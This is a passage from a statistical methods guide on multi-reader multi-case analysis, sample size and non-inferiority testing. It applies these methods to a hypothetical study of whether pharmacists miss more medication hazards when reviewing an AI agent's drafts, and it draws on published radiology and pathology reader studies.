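The simple formula needs a score for every case. A catch rate provides one, but an AUC doesn't, because it compares pairs of cases. The statisticians Nancy Obuchowski and Howard Rockette solved this in 1995 by starting from each reader's overall score. Their method now handles catch rates, AUCs and almost any other measure, including the net benefit formula that weighs misses against false alarms. The model for reviewer j's score under condition i is

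θ̂_ij = μ + τ_i + R_j + (τR)_ij + ε_ij

where μ is the overall average, τ_i is the effect of the condition and R_j is the reviewer's general skill. The interaction (τR)_ij captures how much more or less the condition affects this reviewer than others, and its variance is σ²_TR. The error ε_ij, with variance σ²_ε, covers the luck of which cases were in the study and the reviewer's own inconsistency.

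These errors are correlated because everyone judges the same cases. The model uses three covariances, which measure how much two scores tend to be too high or too low together.

| Covariance | Scores it links | How it could arise in the pharmacist study |
|---|---|---|
| Cov1 | Same reviewer, different conditions | The files happen to suit one pharmacist's specialty, which raises both of that pharmacist's scores |
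| Cov2 | Different reviewers, same condition | The drafts happen to be unusually misleading, which lowers everyone's score with the draft |
| Cov3 | Different reviewers, different conditions | The hazards happen to be unusually obvious, which raises everyone's scores both ways |

Obvious hazards raise Cov2 as well as Cov3, since they help two pharmacists who work under the same condition too. Subtracting Cov3 from Cov2 leaves the shared luck that affects one condition and not the other. The variance of the difference between two conditions is

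(2/r)[σ²_TR + σ²_ε − Cov1 + (r − 1)(Cov2 − Cov3)]

Cov1 is subtracted because luck that raises both of a pharmacist's scores cancels out in the difference between them. Because the last part is multiplied by (r − 1), adding reviewers never averages away the luck they share.

For catch rates, this is the simple formula in different notation. Hillis and Schartz show that σ²_TR is half the variance of the reviewers' true differences between conditions, so 2σ²_TR = s²_R. Similarly, 2(Cov2 − Cov3) = s²_C/n and 2(σ²_ε − Cov1) = (s²_C + s²_E)/n. For the pharmacists, the variance is (2/12)[0.005 + 0.00397 + 11 × 0.0005] = 0.00241, as before.

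Smith and Hillis (2025), in *MRMCaov for R User Guide*, apply the method to a real study in which five radiologists looked for aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's largest artery, on two types of MRI scan. Of the 114 patients, 45 had a tear. The radiologists caught 82.2% of the tears on one type of scan and 92.0% on the other. The estimated variances and covariances were σ²_TR = 0.00078, σ²_ε = 0.00237, Cov1 = 0.00099, Cov2 = 0.00101 and Cov3 = 0.00066. These give a standard error of 3.8 points and a 95% interval of 1.8 to 17.8 points for the 9.8-point difference.

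Converted to the simple formula, those estimates are about 0.0016 for readers, 0.032 for cases and 0.092 for everything else. The case variance is close to the one invented for the pharmacists, but the reader variance is much smaller. The benefit of the better scan typically varied by 4 points between radiologists, while the effect of the draft varied by 10 points between pharmacists. Five readers are too few to estimate this figure precisely, and people may differ more in how much they trust an agent than in how well they read a clearer picture. Treating the 225 pairs of readings as independent would have given a standard error of about 2.4 points instead of 3.8.

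The same data also show why researchers should choose their main measure in advance. The difference in catch rate is statistically significant. The difference in pair-counting AUC is 0.044, but its interval just includes zero (−0.0004 to 0.088). With fitted ROC curves, the AUC difference is 0.041 and its interval is wider (−0.014 to 0.095). One radiologist's fitted curve had an AUC of exactly 1 because the software had too few intermediate points to fit. A researcher who tried all three measures and reported only the best result would overstate its certainty.

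Obuchowski and Rockette's original test was too cautious because it assumed that the data contained very little information about the size of the errors. *Obuchowski Rockette (OR) Analysis*, a chapter of an online textbook, describes a simulation of 2,000 studies in which the two conditions were equally good. A sound test would have wrongly found a difference in about 100 of them, but the original test did so in none.

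Stephen Hillis of the University of Iowa corrected this with a new formula for the degrees of freedom, which determine how many standard errors the interval extends each way. The original rule gives r − 1 degrees of freedom, or 11 for the pharmacists, and an interval of 4 to 26 points. Hillis's formula gives about 32 and the interval of 5 to 25. Current software uses his formula, but sample-size tables based on the old rule greatly overstate how many readers and cases are needed.

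### Pseudovalues and U-statistics

Donald Dorfman, Kevin Berbaum and Charles Metz had published a different solution in 1992. Their method creates a score for each case by leaving the case out and seeing how the overall result changes, a technique called the jackknife. If a reader's score is θ̂ with all c cases and θ̂_(k) without case k, the pseudovalue for case k is

Y_k = cθ̂ − (c − 1)θ̂_(k)

Suppose a reader has an AUC of 0.850 on 100 cases and 0.852 when one scan is left out. That scan's pseudovalue is 100 × 0.850 − 99 × 0.852 = 0.652, which is below 0.850 because including the scan lowers the reader's AUC. The analyst then runs an ordinary analysis of variance on the pseudovalues, with readers and cases as random factors. For a catch rate, the pseudovalue is 1 for a hazard the pharmacist caught and 0 for one the pharmacist missed, so the method produces the same spreadsheet of differences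 as before.

Critics of the Dorfman-Berbaum-Metz method object that the pseudovalues it analyses are not really independent observations, although the method has performed well in simulations. The University of Iowa's *Software Background* explains that this method and the Obuchowski-Rockette method are equivalent when they use the same settings. It recommends Obuchowski-Rockette because that method's parameters are easier to interpret.

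Pseudovalues can cause confusion. Hillis and Schartz noticed that 14 of 20 published estimates of σ²_TR for AUC were above 0.125, the highest value possible if every reader does at least as well as guessing. They suspect that the researchers forgot to divide by the number of cases, 529.

In 2006, Brandon Gallas of the FDA took a third approach using U-statistics, which are averages over pairs or larger groups of observations. The pair-counting AUC and the catch rate are both U-statistics. Their variance can be estimated directly from the data, without a model of how scores or errors are distributed. For a difference in catch rates, the analyst multiplies the differences D together two at a time. The variance estimate needs only four averages of these products, one each for pairs of differences that share both the pharmacist and the file, only the pharmacist, only the file, or neither. The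 method doesn't work for measures that aren't U-statistics, such as the area under a fitted curve.

*Roe and Metz identical-test simulation model for validating multi-reader methods of analysis* (Hillis, 2023) reports that Gallas's test statistic for comparing two AUCs is the same as an Obuchowski-Rockette statistic without the constraint that Cov2 be at least as large as Cov3. The true values always satisfy this constraint, but the estimates can violate it by chance, in which case standard Obuchowski-Rockette software sets the difference to zero. Gallas's statistic doesn't make this correction, so its estimated variance can be negative, which makes the test impossible to calculate.

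This happens most often when the two conditions are nearly the same. In Hillis's simulations of two identical conditions, about 10% of studies with three readers and 50 cases had a negative variance, compared with 0.3% of studies with ten readers and 100 cases. The pharmacist study could produce a negative variance if it compared the same draft with and without links to the lab results.

For catch rates in a fully crossed study, all three methods reduce to the mean-square calculation given earlier. They differ only in their degrees of freedom and in how they handle negative estimates, so using one of them matters much more than which one is chosen.

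### Mixed logistic regression

A hospital may also want to know whether the draft does more harm when a hazard is buried, or when the pharmacist is newly qualified. Mixed logistic regression can include such factors alongside the random variation between pharmacists and files. It models the log-odds of a correct answer, where the odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Song, Xu and Xiong, in *Evaluating MRMC Studies with Binary Endpoints*, give the basic equation:

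log-odds of a correct answer = μ + α_i + R_j + C_k + (αR)_ij + (αC)_ik + (RC)_jk + (αRC)_ijk

Here α_i is the effect of the condition, R_j is the reviewer's skill and C_k is how easy the case is. The terms in brackets let each of these effects depend on the others. (αR) and (αC) are essential here because they let the draft's effect vary between pharmacists and between files. A model without them assumes that the draft changes everyone's log-odds by the same amount on every file, and its standard error will usually be too small.

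That simpler model is common. *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases* used Obuchowski-Rockette for its main analysis of sensitivity and specificity, treating both readers and cases as random. It used secondary mixed models to test whether the effect of AI differed between three eye diseases, but the model for overall accuracy included random effects only for readers' general skill and cases' general difficulty. This is sensible as long as the main conclusion comes from the Obuchowski-Rockette analysis.

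Log-odds also take some care to interpret. A draft that lowers the catch rate from 60% to 45% cuts the odds by about 45%, and the same proportional cut in the odds would lower a catch rate of 90% only to 83%. When the model's results are converted back into percentages, the figure for an average pharmacist and an average hazard differs from the overall catch rate. If that figure is 80%, and differences between pharmacists and hazards have a combined standard deviation of 1.5 on the log-odds scale, the catch rate across all pharmacists and hazards is about 73%, because hard hazards lower the average more than easy ones raise it. Song and colleagues warn that some investigators report the figure for the average person and case as if it were the overall rate. The software may also fail to find a stable solution, especially with few reviewers and many random terms.

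*MRMCbinary* (Lee and Lee, 2026) offers a related method, conditional logistic regression. For two conditions, its score test is equivalent to McNemar's test, which counts the answers that changed in each direction and leaves out those that stayed the same. McNemar's test assumes that separate pairs are independent, so on the pharmacists' 480 pairs it would imply a standard error close to the naive 2.6 points. It can show that the draft changed these pharmacists' answers on these files, but it would overstate the certainty about other pharmacists or files if the effect varied between people or files.

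The bootstrap estimates uncertainty without a statistical model. The analyst draws new sets of reviewers and cases at random from the study, with repeats allowed, and measures how much the result changes. Song and colleagues caution that a few reviewers or cases can't represent the whole population, so the estimated uncertainty may be wrong. The method also fails when scores are near 0% or 100%. If every pharmacist caught every hazard, every new sample would show a perfect score, so the estimated uncertainty would be zero.

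### Choosing a method

The Obuchowski-Rockette method is the natural choice for the pharmacist study's main result. Researchers can run it in MRMCaov, a free package for the statistical language R, or in the Iowa group's free standalone programs. If a pharmacist drops out halfway, or pharmacists read different numbers of files, *iMRMC* (2024) is more suitable because it handles missing readings and irregular designs. The FDA describes this software on its website.

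| What the researchers need | Method | Free software |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in catch rate, false-alarm rate, AUC or net benefit | Obuchowski-Rockette | MRMCaov for the rates and AUC |
| Difference in rates or pair-counting AUC, with missing readings or an irregular design | Gallas | iMRMC |
| Effect of severity, visibility or experience on yes-or-no answers | Mixed logistic regression | General packages for R |
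| Whether the condition changed the answers in this particular study | Conditional logistic regression | MRMCbinary |

The methods can give different impressions of the same study because they test different things. *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* used Obuchowski-Rockette for the AUC and mixed models for the yes-or-no decisions. The AUC improved modestly, but diagnostic accuracy didn't change significantly. Readers may have ranked the patients slightly better without making noticeably better decisions about whom to recall.

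### Variation between the agent's runs

An agent can omit the same hazard in two drafts that look quite different. One might list five other problems in confident detail, and the other might say that the kidney results were unavailable, which would prompt most pharmacists to check them. The choice of draft is therefore another source of luck. If s²_G is the variance between drafts of the same file, and the researchers use m drafts per file and share them evenly among the reviewers, the formula becomes

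s²_R/r + s²_C/n + s²_G/(nm) + s²_E/(rn)

where s²_C now covers only differences between the files themselves. With one frozen draft per file, researchers can't separate the two variances, but they don't have to. The 40 files bring 40 separate drafts, so the ordinary case term already includes both kinds of luck.

Suppose that 0.01 of the pharmacists' case variance of 0.04 comes from the drafts. Using three drafts of each file would then lower the standard error only from 4.9 to 4.7 points. That improvement is too small to justify preparing and checking 80 more drafts, unless the hospital wants to know how much the agent's wording matters.

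Using many drafts of a few files is far worse. If researchers counted ten drafts from each of four files as 40 cases, they would still report a standard error of about 5 points. The correct figure would be nearly 10, because the study would have only four patients.

When the agent runs live, each pharmacist gets a different run, and the variation between runs becomes part of s²_E.

Reviewers also vary from one occasion to the next. Hillis and Schartz split σ²_ε into a part due to the cases and a part due to the reviewer's inconsistency, and note that separating them requires repeated readings. Without repeated readings, researchers can only set an upper limit on the inconsistency, which is σ²_ε − Cov1 − (Cov2 − Cov3). In the study of aortic tears, that limit is 0.0010, so inconsistency accounts for at most 43% of the error variance in each radiologist's catch rate.

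The pharmacists' second unaided reading allows a direct estimate of their inconsistency. If they change their answer on 20% of the hazards between the two unaided readings, the variance due to inconsistency is half of that, or 0.10 per answer. A difference between two answers contains twice as much of this variance, so about 0.20 of the 0.2775 in s²_E would be inconsistency, assuming pharmacists are equally inconsistent when they have the draft. The remaining 0.08 would reflect real differences in which drafts mislead which pharmacists. Averaging the two unaided answers lowers the standard error only from 4.9 to 4.8 points.

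### A brain-tumor study

*Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues, 2025) used MRMCaov in a study of eleven British radiologists. Doctors often inject a contrast agent during a brain scan because it makes some tumors light up. The radiologists had to predict whether a tumor would light up from scans taken without the injection. Each judged 100 scans, first alone and then with an AI model's prediction. Half of the scans showed tumors that did light up after the injection.

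| | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Radiologists alone | 69.8% |
| Radiologists with the model | 74.3% |
| Model alone | 82.4% |
| Model adjusted using the radiologists' answers | 84.1% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of catch rate and specificity, the same crude area measure used for the stroke readers. The radiologists improved with help but remained 8 points below the deference baseline. The best result came from a formula that combined the model's prediction with the radiologists' unaided answers and confidence, mainly where the model was uncertain. Its 1.7-point gain over the model alone is promising but small compared with the reported 5-point margin of error on each figure.

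The 95% intervals for the radiologists' accuracy are 65.8% to 73.9% alone and 71.1% to 77.5% with the model. The overlap between these intervals is a poor test of the difference because the same people read the same scans both ways, so some of the random variation cancels out when one figure is subtracted from the other. The comparison needs an interval for the difference itself. The catch rate and specificity also don't fit the accuracy figures. For the radiologists alone, they were 79.8% and 51.5%, which average about 66% instead of 70%. Ruffle and colleagues used MRMCaov for catch rate, specificity and AUC but averaged accuracy across readers, which may explain the mismatch.

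The study was far from fully crossed, since each of the 564 scans had about two readers and any two radiologists shared only 2 to 18 scans. Using so many scans makes the case term small. But the analysis has to estimate the covariances between radiologists' results from the few scans each pair shared, so those estimates are probably imprecise.

Eight of the eleven radiologists became more accurate with the model, one stayed the same and two became slightly less accurate. The two declines could be due to chance, so they don't show that the model harms certain radiologists. If the radiologists' answers varied as much as the pharmacists' do, each person's measured change would have a standard error of 5.6 points just from which scans were used and how inconsistently that person answered. With that much error, about two of the eleven would appear to get worse even if the model truly helped every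 radiologist by the average 4.5 points.

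## How many reviewers and how many cases are needed

With twelve pharmacists and 40 hidden hazards, the change in catch rate has a standard error of 4.9 percentage points. If the agent's draft lowered the catch rate by 5 points, the study would have only about a one in six chance of detecting it. The chance that a study gives a statistically significant result when a true difference of a given size exists is called its power. Researchers can calculate power before they recruit anyone, and most aim for 80%.

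A study has 80% power to detect a true difference of about 2.8 standard errors, which for the pharmacists is 2.8 × 4.9 = 14 points. The multiplier is 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 because a result is usually significant if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, and 80% of results fall no more than 0.84 standard errors short of the true difference. A study with 80% power would still miss a real loss of this size one time in five, so a hospital looking for harm may prefer 90%. That raises the multiplier to 3.24 and the detectable difference to 16 points.

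### Choosing the smallest difference that matters

Hillis and Schartz describe a planning process in which researchers pick the smallest difference that would matter in practice, then calculate how many readers and cases they need to detect it. If a study of that size isn't feasible, they change the target difference or the statistical power and recalculate.

Suppose the agent's drafts omit 200 real hazards a year at the invented hospital. A fall of 10 percentage points in the catch rate would mean 20 more missed hazards a year, which the hospital decides it would not accept. The planned study can detect only falls of 14 points or more. The hospital can enlarge the study or knowingly accept that it may miss a 10-point fall. It shouldn't claim that 14 points was always the smallest fall that mattered.

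Some researchers instead plan around the difference they saw in a pilot, a small preliminary study. The textbook chapter *Sample size estimation* describes two versions of this, using the study of aortic tears as the pilot. The first uses the observed difference in AUC between the two types of scan, 0.044, which ten readers would need 163 cases to detect. The second, "best-case" version adds two standard errors, raising the assumed difference to 0.088. By the same formula, ten readers would then need only about 35 cases, but a study that small would probably miss a difference of 0.044. Hillis and Schartz accept planning around a pilot's result when it is hard to say what difference would matter clinically, but for missed overdoses that is rarely hard to say.

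### Getting the variances from a pilot

A pilot is more useful for estimating how much the effect varies between reviewers and between cases. Hillis, Obuchowski and Berbaum, in *Power Estimation for Multireader ROC Methods* (2011), stress that the pilot should match the planned study in reader expertise and choice of cases. A pilot that used only the hospital's most senior pharmacists, or only obvious overdoses, would give the wrong variances for the main study.

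Even a well-matched pilot gives only a rough estimate of power. *Power Estimation for Multireader ROC Methods* includes a simulation of a planned study with ten readers and 200 cases, whose true power was 78%. When power was estimated from pilots with five readers and 100 cases, the middle half of the estimates ranged from 66% to 91%. With pilots as large as the main study, the middle half still ranged from 68% to 86%.

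Chakraborty, in *Prediction Accuracy of a Sample-size Estimation Method for ROC Studies* (2010), simulated thousands of pilot studies, each with five readers and 100 cases. He used each pilot to choose the number of cases for a ten-reader study, then checked whether that study's true power fell between 75% and 90%. Power was in that range for 38% of the pilots when the readers were fairly alike, and for 26% when they differed more. With 15 readers in the pilot, the figures rose to 48% and 36%.

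The variation between reviewers is the hardest part to estimate, because a pilot with five pharmacists contains only five examples of how the draft affects a person. If the variance estimated from such a pilot were 0.01, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.004 to 0.08, even if the files added no noise. The smallest difference that the full study with twelve pharmacists could detect would then be somewhere between 12 and 26 points. Researchers should calculate the study's size for several plausible variances and compare the results with similar published studies.

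Without a pilot, researchers have to guess the variances. *MRMCsamplesize* (Robert, Sathyamurthy and Putha) presents free software that takes ranges instead, since people find it easier to guess the gap between the best and worst reader. With ten readers, dividing that gap by about three gives the standard deviation of their skill. The software also needs the correlation between readers' skill under one condition and their skill under the other, and its default is 0.8, a value from radiology. If the gap between the best and worst of ten pharmacists is 30 points, a correlation of 0.8 implies a reviewer variance of about 0.004 for the draft's effect, and a correlation of 0.5 implies about 0.01. The lower correlation may be more realistic for oversight, because a pharmacist who is excellent alone could trust the draft too much.

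### Why three readers are too few

Hillis and Schartz work through an example with the aortic scans. They want 80% power to detect an AUC difference of 0.05, with conclusions that apply to other readers and patients.

| Readers | Cases needed | Total readings under both conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | More than 2,000 | More than 12,000 |
| 5 | 213 | 2,130 |
| 6 | 170 | 2,040 |
| 7 | 148 | 2,072 |
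| 8 | 134 | 2,144 |

The total amount of reading hardly changes between five readers and eight, so researchers can recruit more readers or collect more cases, whichever is easier. With only three readers, extra cases can't make up for the missing readers, because the benefit of the better scan varies between readers, with a standard deviation of about 0.020 in this example. That variation alone gives a standard error of 0.020/√3 = 0.012, which no number of extra cases can reduce.

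Three readers also give a poor estimate of that variation, which raises the threshold for significance. As the number of cases grows, the threshold approaches 4.3 standard errors, compared with the usual 1.96. The observed difference would then have to reach about 4.3 × 0.0116 = 0.050 to be significant, which is as large as the true difference. Power therefore levels off at a little over 60%.

A small change in the assumed variation between readers can make a study with few readers unworkable. *Power Estimation for Multireader ROC Methods* uses the same scans but fitted ROC curves. It estimates that a study with three readers needs 559 cases if the scans' relative benefit is the same for every reader, but 1,898 if that benefit varies between readers with a standard deviation of 0.014. With ten readers, the same change raises the requirement only from 162 cases to 174. Adding readers therefore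 also protects a study against a wrong assumption about this variation.

Hillis and Schartz set the minimum at four readers, and Robert and colleagues recommend at least five. Obuchowski (2000) found that four are usually inadequate when readers differ a lot from one another or when individual readers are inconsistent. People deciding how far to trust an agent could easily vary in these ways, so four readers are too few for most oversight studies.

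Using different readers in each condition requires more readers and more readings. In the same example from Hillis and Schartz, a study with 20 readers, ten in each condition, needs 135 cases and 2,700 readings, compared with 2,144 readings for a study with eight readers who work in both conditions.

### Sizing the pharmacist study

The table applies the 2.8 rule to the pharmacists' variances from the previous section (0.01 for reviewers, 0.04 for files and 0.2775 for everything else). The last column allows for the small number of reviewers.

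| Pharmacists | Hidden hazards | Pairs of answers | Detectable difference, 2.8 rule | Allowing for few reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 120 | 480 | 16 points | 23 points |
| 12 | 40 | 480 | 14 points | 14 points |
| 24 | 20 | 480 | 15 points | 15 points |
| 24 | 40 | 960 | 12 points | 12 points |
| 12 | 80 | 960 | 11 points | 12 points |
| 24 | 80 | 1,920 | 9 points | 9 points |
| 12, in four groups of three | 40 (10 per group) | 120 | 18 points | 19 points |

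The first three studies need the same number of readings, and by the simple rule they look almost equally good. But the rule underestimates the smallest difference that the study with four pharmacists can detect, which is about 23 points. Figures from Robert and colleagues imply a multiplier of 4.3 for four readers, 3.5 for six, 3.1 for ten and 3.0 for twenty. These multipliers are slightly too large when much of the uncertainty comes from the cases, because they are based on the older rule for degrees of freedom. The last column uses Hillis's newer formula.

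For a fixed amount of reading, the standard error is smallest when

cases ÷ reviewers = case variance ÷ reviewer variance

For the pharmacists this ratio is 0.04/0.01 = 4, so the best way to divide 480 pairs is about 11 pharmacists and 44 hazards. The catch rates for the aortic scans gave variances of about 0.032 for patients and 0.0016 for radiologists, a ratio of 20, which would favor about five radiologists and 98 patients with a tear. This helps explain why radiologists can often compare two kinds of image with only a few readers. If the pharmacists' larger reviewer variance is realistic, oversight studies need more reviewers than radiology studies usually have.

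The work needed to add cases or reviewers can change the best balance between them. Each new hazard needs a patient file, a realistic draft and the verdict of three senior pharmacists, while each new reviewer needs many hours away from the wards. With four groups, each pharmacist does only a quarter of the reading, but the detectable difference rises from 14 points to 18. Two groups of six would halve the reading and raise the detectable difference only to 15 points, which is probably the better compromise.

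The hospital needs about 24 pharmacists and 60 hidden hazards to detect the 10-point loss it would not accept. With 12 pharmacists, it would need about 143 hazards. Seven pharmacists would not be enough, however many files they read, because the differences between them would alone make the standard error too large. With two sound files for every hazardous one and three readings of each file, the study with 24 pharmacists would take about 1,300 hours of their time, three times as long as the original plan.

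Detecting smaller differences soon requires an impractically large study. Detecting a loss of 7 points instead of 14 takes about 39 pharmacists and 129 hazards, or more than 5,000 pairs of answers instead of 480. Comparisons between types of hazard are also weak. With the original 12 pharmacists and 40 hazards, the draft's effect on the 21 buried hazards would have to differ from its effect on the 19 in plain sight by about 22 points for the study to detect the difference reliably. A study of this size can seldom do more than suggest that buried hazards are the bigger problem.

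### Tables for CAD studies and the size of published ones

A scan may show several polyps, and a patient file may contain several medication problems. Obuchowski and Hillis (2011) adapted the usual sample size calculations to such cases in *Sample size tables for computer-aided detection studies*, which lists how many patients and readers a study needs. They took their starting values from two large studies of computer-aided detection and warn that the resulting numbers may be higher than many such studies need. They suggest using the tables to check whether a study is feasible, and advise researchers to do their own calculation with any pilot data they have.

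Several findings in one patient provide more information than a single finding, but less than the same number of findings in separate patients. Robert and colleagues use the formula

faulty cases needed = N × [1 + ρ(s − 1)]/s

where N is the number needed with one finding each, s is the average number of findings per faulty case, and ρ is the correlation between findings in the same case. In their example, 20 readers need 218 colon scans with polyps, plus as many without, to detect an AUC difference of 0.05. If the scans with polyps have 1.25 each on average and ρ is 0.5, the requirement falls to 197 of each kind.

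By this formula, 30 files with two hidden hazards each would be as useful to the pharmacist study as 40 files with one each. Saving 10 files this way is probably not worthwhile, because a pharmacist who finds one hazard may search the rest of the file harder or feel that the job is done. Either reaction would change the catch rate for the second hazard.

Most published studies are small. The 51 studies that Dendumrongsup and colleagues reviewed had a median of six readers and 48 patients with the disease, and 69% used fewer than ten readers. If an agent's effect varied as much as it does in the pharmacist example, a study with six reviewers and 48 faulty cases could reliably detect only changes of about 19 points or more.

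AI studies have not been much larger. In *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, Zhao, Packer and colleagues (2025) reviewed 34 studies in which clinicians looked for cancer with and without AI. The studies had a median of 5.5 readers and about 160 images. Eight had only two or three readers, including one in which two radiologists judged 622 cases. That many cases can provide a good deal of evidence about those two radiologists, but very little about how any other radiologist would perform.

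Some recent teams have recruited more people. *Assessment of deep learning assistance for the pathological diagnosis of gastric cancer* used a pilot study and Hillis's software to choose 16 pathologists and 100 slides, for more than 90% power. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, from Singapore, had 17 radiologists and 500 cases. It cited the four-reader minimum but included at least four radiologists at each of three levels of seniority, which is sensible when junior and senior staff may respond differently to AI.

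### Why "no significant difference" does not mean safe

Suppose the pharmacists catch 60% of the hidden hazards alone and 54% with the draft. With a standard error of 4.9 points, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 16 points to a gain of 4. The data are therefore compatible with as many as 16 more missed hazards in every 100, which is more than the hospital was willing to accept. Yet because the difference is not statistically significant, the agent's maker might report that the draft had no significant effect on safety.

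A small study will usually find no significant difference whether or not the agent does harm, so a maker who wanted reassurance could get it by recruiting fewer people. Researchers who hope for an improvement tend to treat the same result as inconclusive. Dendumrongsup and colleagues found that when AUC did not change significantly, researchers attributed this to the study being too small, not to the new test failing to help.

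Hillis and Schartz recommend reporting the interval and checking whether it contains differences that would matter. If it does, the study is inconclusive. If it doesn't, a result near zero is informative because the interval rules out an important change.

A non-inferiority test formalizes this rule. Before the study, researchers set a margin, the largest loss they would accept. They conclude that the new way of working is "non-inferior" only if the entire 95% interval for the loss lies below the margin. This reverses the burden of proof, so a small or careless study now tends to fail the test.

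The size of the study depends on the distance between the margin and the true effect. Hillis and Schartz use an AUC margin of 0.03 and assume that the new test's true AUC is 0.02 higher than the old one's. The distance is 0.05, so the study needs the same numbers of readers and cases as their earlier example. If the new test were only as good as the old one, the distance would shrink to 0.03 and the study would have to be much larger.

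Suppose the draft makes no difference on average, but its effect varies between pharmacists and between files as before. The table shows roughly how many pharmacists and files the hospital would need for an 80% chance of proving non-inferiority.

| Largest acceptable loss | Pharmacists | Hidden hazards |
|---|---|---|
| 14 points | 12 | 40 |
| 10 points | 21 | 68 |
| 5 points | 73 | 242 |

Few hospitals could run the last of these alone, but several could run it together. A hospital should choose the margin by weighing the harm that extra misses would cause against what it gains in return, such as time for other patients. A wide margin makes the study more affordable, but a margin of 14 points would let the hospital call the draft non-inferior even if it caused reviewers to miss 28 more of the 200 omitted hazards a year.

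Every version of the agent also has to be compared with the same baseline. If each update may be up to 5 points worse than the version before it, four updates could each pass the test and together lower the catch rate by 20 points. Comparing every version with unaided pharmacists avoids this.

A study can show both non-inferiority and statistically significant harm. In a very large study, the interval might run from a loss of 1 point to a loss of 4. The draft would then pass a non-inferiority test with a 5-point margin, even though it almost certainly makes the pharmacists miss more hazards. A hospital may reasonably accept that loss, provided it sees the interval as well as the word "non-inferior".

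### Rare disasters

Some errors are so serious that even a single miss is too many, such as a tenfold overdose of a heart drug. A hospital might hope to show that its pharmacists always catch them. Suppose they catch all 40 in a test with 40 independent trials. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of seeing no misses is (1 − p)⁴⁰. Setting this to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/40) = 0.072

so a true miss rate of about 7% is still compatible with a perfect score. A handy approximation is 3 divided by the number of trials. To rule out a miss rate above 1%, the pharmacists would need a perfect score in 299 trials, and to rule out one above 0.1% they would need 2,995.

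Different pharmacists' results on the same cases may not be independent, so counting them as separate trials can make the miss rate look too low. If twelve pharmacists all caught the same 40 hazards, counting 480 independent successes would suggest a miss rate below 0.6%. But perhaps 7% of such hazards would be missed by every pharmacist. A sample of 40 would still have a 5% chance of containing none of them, and asking more pharmacists to read the same files would not reveal the problem. A small sample of pharmacists has a similar limit. More than a fifth of all pharmacists could be prone to missing these hazards, and a study of twelve could still include none of them.

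The limits are even looser for particular kinds of hazard. Only 23 of the 40 hidden hazards are severe, so a team that catches all 23 could still have a true miss rate of 12% for severe hazards. Four of the hazards involve an essential medicine left out, and catching all four is consistent with missing more than half of such cases in general.

Seeding at least makes such a test possible. An agent that hides a potentially fatal error once in 10,000 drafts would take about 400,000 drafts to produce 40 of them. At 100,000 drafts a year, it would hide about ten such errors a year, and reviewers who missed 7% of them would let through about two every three years. Perfect scores on 40 seeded drafts can't rule out that miss rate, so a hospital that finds it unacceptable needs another safeguard, such as software that blocks any dose above a fixed limit.

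## Detecting misses that the agent's help causes

The agent's draft causes a miss only if the same pharmacist, working alone on the same file, would have caught the hazard. Nobody can observe both outcomes, so researchers have to estimate how often the draft causes a miss.

Counting how often people agree with a wrong AI can greatly overstate how many errors the AI caused. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, had eight pathologists diagnose 658 cases with and without an AI model's prediction, four weeks apart. The prediction was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 aided readings, and the pathologist's final diagnosis matched the wrong prediction in 93 of those (78%). But in 81 of the 93, the pathologist was also wrong without the model. In the other 12, the pathologist was right without the model and wrong with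 it. The model mostly failed on cases that the pathologists also found hard. Without the model, at most 39 of the 120 corresponding diagnoses were right (33%), compared with 83% across the whole trial.

An average gain can also hide misses that the agent's help causes. In the same trial, accuracy rose from 83% to 92%, with 477 diagnoses changing from wrong to right and 32 from right to wrong. As a hypothetical example, suppose 1,000 patient files each contain one hazard, and the agent's drafts list 900 of the hazards and omit 100. Pharmacists working alone catch 70% of the hazards in each group. With the drafts, they catch 95% of the listed hazards and 55% of the omitted ones. Their overall catch rate rises to 91%, but they catch 15 fewer of the omitted hazards than they would alone. A study can reveal this loss only if it reports results for the files with omitted hazards separately.

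### Testing the same hazard with and without the agent

The most informative test has the same reviewer judge the same hazard with and without the agent, with the order balanced across reviewers. If reviewers would remember the case, researchers can randomly assign different reviewers to the two conditions and compare catch rates on the same hazards. This second design measures the agent's net effect, but it can't show which catches a particular reviewer lost or gained.

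The paired version also needs the second unaided reading planned for the invented study, because a pharmacist may catch a hazard in March and miss it in April for reasons unrelated to the agent. Suppose the twelve pharmacists make 336 of the 480 possible catches (70%) in their first unaided reading and 264 (55%) with the draft. With the draft, they lose 120 of the catches they made in the first reading and gain 48 new ones. In the second unaided reading, they lose 60 and gain 60. The table divides the 480 pairs of pharmacist and hazard by whether the pharmacist caught the hazard in the first unaided reading.

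| First reading alone | Pairs | Caught in second reading alone | Caught with the draft | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caught | 336 | 276 (82%) | 216 (64%) | −60 |
| Missed | 144 | 60 (42%) | 48 (33%) | −12 |
| Total | 480 | 336 (70%) | 264 (55%) | −72 |

Ordinary inconsistency would have produced 60 of the 120 losses, so the draft accounts for the other 60. It also accounts for 12 missing gains, hazards that the pharmacists overlooked the first time but would have caught on a second try without the draft. Together these make up the net fall of 72 catches, or 15 percentage points. Blaming the draft for all 120 losses would overstate the damage by two-thirds.

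The figure of 72 is a minimum for this set of readings. If the draft also helped readers catch some omitted hazards, perhaps by leaving more time to read the records, it must have caused more than 72 misses for the net fall to be the same. The standard error is 4.9 points, so the net fall could plausibly be anywhere from about 24 to 120 catches. Both comparisons also need similar gaps between sessions, so that memory affects them equally.

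### Why no single miss can be labelled with certainty

The pharmacists missed 216 hazards with the draft, and the draft caused at least 72 of those misses (a third), but we can't tell from the counts which ones. Even a pharmacist who caught an overdose in both unaided readings and missed it with the draft may have missed it by chance. A pharmacist who catches that overdose 90% of the time, with or without the draft, will show this pattern about 8% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1).

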